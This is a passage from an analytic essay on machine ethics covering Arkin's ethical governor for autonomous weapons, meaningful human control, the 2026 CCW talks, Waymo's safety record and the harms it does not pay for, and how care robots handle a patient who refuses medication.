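Arkin claims only that such a robot might follow the law more reliably than soldiers do, and only on narrow kinds of mission. If he is right, more civilians would die under a ban. His argument therefore challenges the dignity argument in particular, which would forbid the robot even if it saved civilian lives.

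To show how a robot could follow the law, Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally regard it as the first working example of ethical machine reasoning. The governor is a separate module that checks every lethal action the rest of the software proposes. It works roughly as follows:

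1. The weapon's planner proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is a tank" or "there is a hospital nearby".
3. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It also looks for an order that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, the weapon holds its fire.
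5. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do more harm than the importance of the target allows, it blocks the attack.

The governor's default is therefore not to shoot. The prohibitions in step 3 are moral constraints. Step 5 is a trade-off, and people have to set beforehand how much civilian harm each level of military importance can justify.

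Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes two other components in Arkin's design, one that constrains the robot's plans as it forms them and one that turns unethical actions into ethical ones. Nallur adds that engineers like constraints for this purpose because software that satisfies a constraint is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state, and it can report which constraint stopped an attack.

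That certainty covers only the reasoning after step 2. If the governor classifies a bus as a troop carrier, it can apply every rule correctly and still let the weapon destroy the bus. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this its central objection, because someone or something must classify the situation before any coded rule can apply. Nallur adds that no known governor could determine whether a response is proportional. Step 5 is consistent with this, since it compares an estimate of harm with a limit that people chose.

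Arkin's group tested a prototype in computer simulations of an uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the governor refused permission to attack them there. These tests showed that the software could apply its rules as written. They did not show that real sensors could supply the facts those rules need, or that the governor would withstand an enemy's attempts to deceive it. Nor did the researchers compare it with soldiers facing the same situations, so they left Arkin's main claim untested. (Arkin later adapted the design to care for patients with Parkinson's disease.)

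The survey, too, supports only part of the claim. It shows that some soldiers abuse civilians and that anger is connected to the abuse. But civilians also die because commanders misjudge a target or accept too much harm, and a machine without anger would make the same errors if its information or limits were wrong, as would every other machine running the same software. Soldiers can also refuse to take part in a massacre, whereas an army that wanted to commit one could delete the governor's prohibitions.

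Much of what Arkin wants is available without autonomous weapons. The governor only blocks attacks that something else proposes, so an army could fit one to weapons that people fire. A remotely operated robot also lets a soldier wait until she is certain without risking her life. Full autonomy mainly adds speed and the ability to fight without a radio link. These help armies, especially when an enemy jams their signals, but do not in themselves protect civilians.

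### What makes human control meaningful

Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", the principle that people must remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars supported the idea before anyone had explained in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to explain it in a form that engineers could use.

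Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza of when people are responsible for their own actions. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help but be unable to leave the house, so she can't act on her reasons for helping. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because he chose the method. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. On their view, people can remain responsible for a task they hand to a machine, but only if two conditions hold.

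**Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from a theory of knowledge by Nozick, on which a person knows something only if the belief would have been different had the facts been different. In the case of a weapon that has to detect children near a target, this gives two requirements:

- If there were no children, the system would not report any.
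- If there were children, the system would report them.

If a weapon's commander would call off an attack because children are present, the weapon must call it off too. A weapon that cannot detect children but strikes an empty building has avoided harming them only by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfectly reliable, so people must decide how reliable a system has to be for each purpose.

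The human reasons that a weapon tracks, or responds to, need not be its operator's. They may come from designers, legislators or commanders, so people must still decide whose reasons count. Tracking also doesn't guarantee good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an illegal attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the weapon is still under control because it is doing what the commander wants, and this control makes the commander guilty.

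Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

To meet this condition, at least one person must both understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know the limits but assume that commanders will answer for the weapon's use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, which creates a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine does harm and no person can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already made this gap a central objection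 to autonomous weapons.

The first half of the condition asks a lot of a commander. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be in the area
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer supervision
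- whether staff could switch it off immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this in practice just because official procedures require it. They also worry that people who rely on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results.

The two conditions help with a dispute about timing. Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Roorda thinks that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch keep enough control, even if nobody takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be near the attack in time or space, but they reject his assumption that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons. They conclude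 that the robots of 2018 would not have been under meaningful control if they had started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, but that future weapons might be in the right kind of operation. Their theory therefore supports strict limits on autonomous weapons, but an outright ban on those that target people needs further support, such as the argument from dignity.

### Approval under time pressure

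Suppose an operator supervises several armed drones. The software draws a box around a truck on her screen and labels it a rocket launcher with 92% confidence, and she has 15 seconds to approve an attack. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because she confirms each target, but she may not have meaningful control over them.

One test for tracking is to add three farm workers to the back of the truck. If the screen shows them, and she has time to notice them and cancel, the attack depends on the facts as tracking requires. If she sees only the box and the label, she will approve the attack whether or not the workers are there. Her approval adds nothing to tracking, and the workers' lives depend on whether the software detects them.

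It is also doubtful that the operator meets the tracing condition. She may know that others will hold her responsible, but she also needs to know how often the software's label is wrong on this road. On the road with five military trucks among 1,000 vehicles, about two out of three targets the software picked would be civilian. A commander who had studied the error rates could meet the condition in her place, but the operator's click would add nothing to what the commander knew.

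*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why putting an operator "in the kill chain" is not enough. Operators often get too little information and time, the way a system presents its output can bias them, and people tend to accept what automated systems suggest. Armies use such software because a person would take too long to work through the whole situation. Kozlovski agrees that involving a person guarantees little when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

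Kozlovski describes a civilian parallel in which Herbert, who makes a company's hiring decisions, rejects an applicant on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe that it isn't. He cannot say why it recommended the rejection, so he merely passes on its recommendation, and it seems unfair to blame him for the discrimination. Kozlovski places Lavender and Maven, two military systems that recommend targets, in the same general category of decision-support software.

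The parallel is imperfect because Herbert has no warning that anything is wrong, whereas an operator can usually tell that 15 seconds is too short. In earlier work on pilots, Van den Hoven argued that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. His argument suggests that if an army gives its operators no chance to check and then sets a pace they cannot keep up with, whoever set the pace may also be responsible.

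Applied to four ways of using a weapon, the two conditions give roughly these results:

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each attack in 15 seconds from a label | Only as good as the software | Weak, unless a commander knows the error rates |
| An operator watches live video for several minutes and can cancel | Good for anything the video shows | Good, with training |
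| A commander sends an autonomous weapon against warships for one hour, in waters without civilian traffic | Good while the waters stay clear | Good, if the commander knows the weapon's limits |
| A commander sends an autonomous weapon over a town for a week | Poor | Poor |

A person who hurriedly approves each attack can have less control than one who sets tight limits on an autonomous weapon. A rule that only required a person to press a button before each attack would permit the first arrangement and forbid the second. To be effective, the rule would also have to guarantee the operator enough time and information. Taking that time is a military disadvantage, since speed is one of the main reasons for using the software, and an army will be reluctant to take two minutes over a decision its enemy makes in two seconds.

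### Where states stand after Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. At their previous review conference, in December 2021, they could not agree to start negotiating new rules. Human Rights Watch blamed the major military powers in *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021).

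A group of government experts then spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), contained a provisional definition of lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human judgment and control, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the report. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international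 law.

These cuts matter for the arguments about human control because, without predictability, a commander cannot foresee the effects of an attack, and without traceability, it is hard to find the person the tracing condition requires. The report calls for human control but omits several properties that an inspector would look for to confirm it. The narrower scope also leaves out human rights law, on which Asaro based much of his case.

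The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They postponed the decision on whether it will be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the mandate uses the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expects the work to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

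The main positions at the conference were:

- **United States:** It preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions in a treaty.
- **Russia:** It argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and it raised procedural objections.
- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama:** They led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

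Support for a treaty grew quickly during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In October, 163 states backed a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, up from 156 for the 2025 resolution. Such resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for one while opposing a treaty.

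Russia's argument has some merit, because distinction and proportionality already apply to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. But neither test sets the limits that would make the weapon's effects predictable: how long it may search, how large an area it may cover, and how much its user must know about the weapon. Voluntary norms could include these limits, but a state that ignored them would not be breaking the law.

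US policy has not required a person to approve each attack either. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons called for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording is closer to Roorda's position than to Asaro's, because a commander could satisfy it by carefully limiting an autonomous weapon before launch. The United States and China accepted a firmer rule for nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them.

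Governments and campaigners disagreed about the Geneva result. The Swiss government welcomed it as a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director said that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). On 24 November its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (quoted from the title of Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

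The experts will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework when they finish drafting. The parties would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, and it would bind only the states that joined it.

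## Do commercial aims already protect people? Evidence from driverless taxis

A taxi company, unlike an army, gains nothing when its machines hurt people. A crash takes a car off the road, brings a claim for damages and scares away customers, and a bad one can put the company out of business. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi, which hit her and dragged her along the street. The taxi belonged to Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on driverless taxis the next year.

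So perhaps a company that pursues only profit will make its cars careful enough without a separate term in their software for harm to people. The hospital robot's objective function, J = T + w · p, helps show when this would work. For a company, w is what an injury costs it. If the company pays in full for every harm its cars do, a planner that minimises the company's costs will treat people as well as one with a moral weight. If other people bear part of the harm, w is too low, and for a harm that costs the company nothing, w is zero.

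Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

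| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Hitting a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Hitting a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The human figures start from police records. Waymo's researchers build the benchmark as follows:

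1. They take crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, both of their cars have been in a crash, whereas a Waymo usually collides with a car from outside the fleet. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
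3. They raise the human injury rate, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting varies from place to place. Without this step, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

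Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it, which probably makes its cars look worse than they are. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that the company reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light.

Other omissions could favour Waymo. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a cyclist swerves around a badly stopped Waymo and a van hits her, her injury doesn't count. (Police records treat human drivers the same way.) The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, though crashes are more common late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how a Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The comparison has no separate figure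 for deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per road death, so human drivers would have had only three or four over this distance.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another problem with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a total covering several years may not describe the cars now on the road.

None of these gaps is likely to explain away a difference of 82%. Insurance claims show a similar difference. In a study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars generated 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Claims are a useful check because they are closer to what the company has to pay for.

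The comparison is strong evidence that a business can run cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but weaker evidence that commercial aims are the reason. Regulation may also contribute, since Waymo needs permits and must report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo's engineers may also have weighed harm to people separately, as designers of planners that distribute risk do, but the company has not published its objective function.

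### Would customers pay to protect strangers?

The paying customer sits inside the car, so a company might be tempted to protect passengers at the expense of everyone else. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan studied what customers want in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), based on six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States:

- In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.
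- In the second, with 451 participants, only 23% approved of the sacrifice if it would save just one pedestrian.
- In the third, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They rated their likelihood of buying a car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.
- In the sixth, 393 people considered a law that would require cars to minimise deaths. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

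Bonnefon and his co-authors worried that such a law could cost lives overall, by putting people off cars that would prevent many ordinary crashes.

Later experiments partly support them. Tripat Gill's *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* (2020) found that people considered harming a pedestrian to save themselves more acceptable when a driverless car made the choice than when they were driving. But Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and Paul van Schaik (2021) found that the gap between approving of a car and wanting to buy it depends on how researchers describe the situation. People became more willing to buy a car that minimises deaths when the question led them to consider the positions of both the passenger and the pedestrian.

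These surveys asked about hypothetical purchases and about forced choices, which De Freitas and colleagues consider too rare to guide engineering. Taxi passengers don't buy the car or choose its settings, and they are more likely to notice the price and the wait. Still, if Waymo had heavily favoured its passengers, pedestrians and cyclists should have gained much less than they did.

The airbag figures show a larger reduction for Waymo's passengers than for people in other vehicles, but this gap probably reflects how people drive near Waymos more than any preference for passengers in the software. Airbags inside the Waymo went off in 0.05 crashes per million miles, against 1.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Airbags in any vehicle went off in 0.29, against 1.61. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives the crashes in which only someone else's airbags went off, 0.24 against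 0.55, a reduction of 56%. A front airbag usually goes off in the car that runs into something, and in many of Waymo's remaining crashes, another driver ran into the Waymo.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo's cars once drove so politely that other drivers hated being stuck behind them. By late 2025, people in San Francisco were noticing that the cars had become more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

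Ludwick also gave reasons concerning other people. Cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and the rules of the road sometimes conflict. For example, a driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line, and Waymo's cars now do so too. Gerdes and Thornton's simulated car did something similar, though the car would have to wait under Gerdes's later, stricter view of traffic rules.

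*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes the experiences of people in and around the cars. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown because the cars weren't agile enough, and one had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there happily, though they sometimes pass other cars so closely that it startles her. Another Waymo began to accelerate as soon as Marc Schreiber had cleared its front, while he was still on the crosswalk. He was "taken off guard" and guessed, correctly, that Waymo had made its cars more aggressive.

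A car that goes around a delivery truck saves time for its passenger, the company and the drivers behind, but puts oncoming drivers at slightly more risk. Nobody would want a Waymo car to wait behind the truck for ten minutes. A car that sets off the instant a pedestrian is out of the way saves the passenger and the company a second or two, but frightens the pedestrian. Ludwick's point about disruption justifies the first manoeuvre much better than the second.

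The change does not seem to have led to more serious injuries. When Bindley wrote, Waymo was reporting 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles. Quartz (2026) reported a figure of 94% over 220 million miles by March 2026, and it was 95% by June. These are running totals, so the reduction must have been larger over the newer miles, though Waymo sometimes revises its methods and the figures may not be strictly comparable. Most of the crashes that Understanding AI reviewed also happened after people had begun to notice the new style.

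Waymo changed how its cars behave around people outside them, partly for commercial reasons, and serious injuries stayed rare. Someone who cares only about injuries could reasonably call that a success, but the crash figures don't include what happened to Schreiber.

### School buses, closed lanes and police signals

Waymo chose to make its cars more assertive. Regulators have also found several other kinds of dangerous driving that the company did not intend, and these faults are weak evidence of which values it built in.

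**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall over a software defect that could make a car slow or stop for such a bus and then pass it anyway. The company said it had updated every affected car the previous month. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the update worked and what caused incidents after it. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update.

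St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no citation involving a school bus since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding in its query, but if most of the violations followed the update, the first repair was at best incomplete.

**Closed freeway lanes.** Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 incidents involving highway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The company stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

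The problem returned in the autumn. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Then, on 10 November, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). Effective 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, though the public learned of the order only on 17 November. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every other market. It said there had been no injuries or collisions.

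In late November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company had fixed one problem before filing but was still working on a remedy for the other. The recall papers list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. For now, Waymo deals with closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways.

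Waymo gained nothing when its cars passed school buses or drove among construction workers. A moral term in the planner might not have helped if the rest of the software wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do. The cars needed better recognition of the situation, or a simple rule to stay stopped until the bus's stop arm folds away.

But Waymo does choose what to do once it knows about a fault. It could have kept its cars off freeways until it had much stronger evidence that the summer's repair worked. Returning in July brought in fares and shortened passengers' journeys, while construction workers bore the risk that the repair would fail. Waymo may have judged that risk to be tiny, and no worker was hurt, but returning was still a trade-off between business and other people's safety. In November the DMV took over that decision.

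The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether the DMV was right. Someone repairing a closed lane can still be at risk even if the injury rate is low elsewhere in the city.

### Harms that cost the operator nothing

An operator has to take injuries seriously because it pays for them. Whether it considers a fright or a delay depends on who experiences it.

Suppose a fleet meets pedestrians on crosswalks a million times a year, and that setting off the moment each one has cleared the car saves three seconds. The saving comes to about 833 hours of driving, worth roughly $16,700 at $20 an hour. If the habit also caused one injury a year that cost the company $50,000, the company would stop it. Now suppose that it injures nobody but frightens 100,000 people. The company loses nothing and keeps the habit. If each of those people would have paid 20 cents to avoid the fright,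 the total harm would be $20,000, more than the saving. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Harm | Who mainly bears it | What the operator pays |
|---|---|---|
| Injury in a crash | The injured person | Damages, repairs, lost customers and perhaps its permit |
| Near miss or fright | Pedestrians and cyclists | Usually nothing |
| Blocked street | Everyone behind the car | Some lost rides, perhaps a fine |
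| Blocked ambulance or fire engine | Patients and people in danger | Little, unless someone can prove what the delay caused |
| Police time spent on a stalled car | Taxpayers | Usually nothing |

The fullest account of these harms is an investigation that CNN (2026) broadcast in June. Its reporters examined public records, including police reports, calls for service and city council meetings, and CNN counted about 1,200 incidents in its data. Waymos drove on the wrong side of the road, and in Phoenix one drove onto light-rail tracks with a passenger inside. Some failed to stop for ambulances, police cars and fire engines or blocked their way, and emergency crews sometimes moved the Waymos themselves.

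In San Francisco, people complained of close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises more of CNN's findings. San Francisco officials said that police often have to help stalled cars, and Waymo has asked officers to check on passengers who would not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. One cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with its cars, which were blocking a bike lane. If she wins, Waymo will pay for that harm, but it pays nothing to the cyclists who had to swerve into traffic at the same spot and were not hurt.

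A driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance can do far more harm than one that frightens someone. Officials in Austin said that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. In Dallas, a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). A remote dispatcher lost time by asking an officer for identification. A patient's death after such a delay could be the worst harm the car ever does, but the operator may pay nothing for it because it may be impossible to show that the patient would have lived without the delay.

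Large numbers of cars can also cause problems that no single car would. Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that after the 2026 Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, Waymos blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours. This gives some support to Ludwick's complaint about passive cars. In uncertain situations, a Waymo takes what the company considers the safest option, which may be to stop, protecting the people in front of the car but potentially trapping those behind it.

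CNN's investigation is better evidence of the kinds of harm that crash statistics omit than of how common they are. Human drivers also block ambulances and frighten pedestrians, but nobody has compiled a matching set of their incidents, so the rates cannot be compared. A driverless car attracts cameras and complaints that an ordinary bad driver would not. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half.

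Near misses would be easier to count if companies had to report them. Federal and state rules do not require Waymo to track them fully, and an Arizona bill to require reporting failed to advance. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether the assertive cars come closer to pedestrians than the polite ones did, even though the cars' sensors constantly measure that distance.

A government can also penalise the company that operates the car. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that California's DMV updated its rules in April 2026 so that police can cite a company for a moving violation when the car has no driver. Before that, officers in San Bruno who stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn had nobody to ticket, and a Waymo operator apologised to them over the car's speaker. The new rules also let local officials keep driverless cars out of an area during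 an emergency. Los Angeles officials reportedly back a bill to penalise robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews.

A citation works like a moral weight, so a company could decide that some violations are worth the price. An order to stay out of an emergency area works like a constraint, at least for a company that obeys it. Liability law adds a financial cost after someone has been hurt. None of these measures covers a car that legally pulls away half a second after a pedestrian clears its path. The company has little financial reason to make the planner account for such conduct, so the planner will do so only if someone decides that it should.

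## Is preventing injury enough? Robots that care for older people

Care robots are a good test of the view that a safe robot needs no further moral limits. A driverless taxi that frightens a pedestrian is gone within seconds, but a care robot may share a home with the same person for years. It could nag her every day to take her tablets, or film her as she undresses, without ever injuring her.

### What care robots do in 2026

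凤凰网's *护工不是人* (2026), an essay on a Chinese news site, divides care into physical labour such as washing and lifting, emotional labour such as patiently answering the same question twenty times, and cognitive labour such as keeping track of medicines. Many robots already in use do a little of the emotional and cognitive labour. Paro, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and voice, has been on sale for about two decades. ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations and gives reminders, has been in the homes of older New Yorkers since 2022 under a state programme. *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a talking doll in a Seoul nursing home that asks a resident how she feels and encourages her to eat and take her medicine. Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026) is about two social robots that work with older people in Germany.

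A few robots touch people, such as one at a care institution in Beijing that moves slowly along residents' backs to give moxibustion, a traditional heat treatment, according to 人民网's *从能用到好用，养老机器人还要迈几道坎* (2026). But robots that lift people or do general housework are mostly still in development. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports on one household that has a robot, but describes home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as "still mostly a pipe dream". Marius Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* covers a plan to rebuild Workerbot9, a robot already in series production, to support care staff and entertain patients.

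The robots now in use act alone only within narrow limits. A companion robot chooses when to speak and what to say, and a delivery robot chooses its path through the hospital, but neither decides on anyone's treatment. The pressure to give robots more to do comes largely from staff shortages. O'Sullivan reports that 31 OECD countries have averaged about five long-term care workers per 100 people over 65 for more than a decade, and that industrialised countries would need over 60% more workers by 2040 just to keep the present ratio of carers to patients.

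Older people want robots that prevent falls, and their carers want help with moving them, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). Both wishes are largely about safety. The best-known list of ethical worries is about other things. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, in *Granny and the robots* (2012), name six:

- less human contact
- a feeling of being treated as an object, with less control over one's life
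- loss of privacy
- loss of personal liberty
- deception and infantilisation
- the question of when an older person should be allowed to control the robot

A safety engineer could include some of these by counting loneliness as damage to health. This approach doesn't work for Formosa and Ryan's example of a robot that presses a patient to take every tablet. Her health may improve, so a planner that counted only damage to health would record a gain.

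### A patient refuses a tablet

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to find a patient, bring her medicine and talk to her. If she refuses the medicine, the robot can accept her refusal, remind her later or email an overseer, usually a doctor or nurse.

As the Andersons explain in Scientific American, the robot balances the duties to prevent harm, bring about a benefit and respect the patient's autonomy. These are prima facie duties, meaning each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Every possible action gets a number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* gives the ranges as −1 to +1 for preventing harm and for autonomy, and −2 to +2 for benefit.

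To decide whether to notify the overseer, the robot subtracts the values for staying silent from the values for notifying. Call the three differences ΔH for harm, ΔB for benefit and ΔA for autonomy. Notifying is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. ΔH ≥ 1
2. ΔB ≥ 3
3. ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1

In other words, the robot notifies the overseer if silence would let the patient come to harm or lose a large benefit. Otherwise, a competent patient's refusal stands. The table applies the rule to three tablets, with the values in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. (The Andersons' own example of a small benefit is a drug that makes the patient more comfortable, but a vitamin would get the same values.)

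| Tablet | Notify | Stay silent | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital drug | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | 2, 0, −2 | Notify |
| Drug that removes debilitating symptoms | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, 4, −2 | Notify |
| Vitamin | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, 2, −2 | Accept the refusal |

When she refuses, the robot can wait before notifying anyone. The overseer enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to develop, and the same for the benefit. The duty values then change over time. Suppose they grow linearly and reach their maximum after four hours. The robot notifies the overseer about the vital drug after two hours, when ΔH reaches 1, and about the drug against debilitating symptoms after three hours, when ΔB reaches 3. It never notifies the overseer about the vitamin, because ΔB never exceeds 2.

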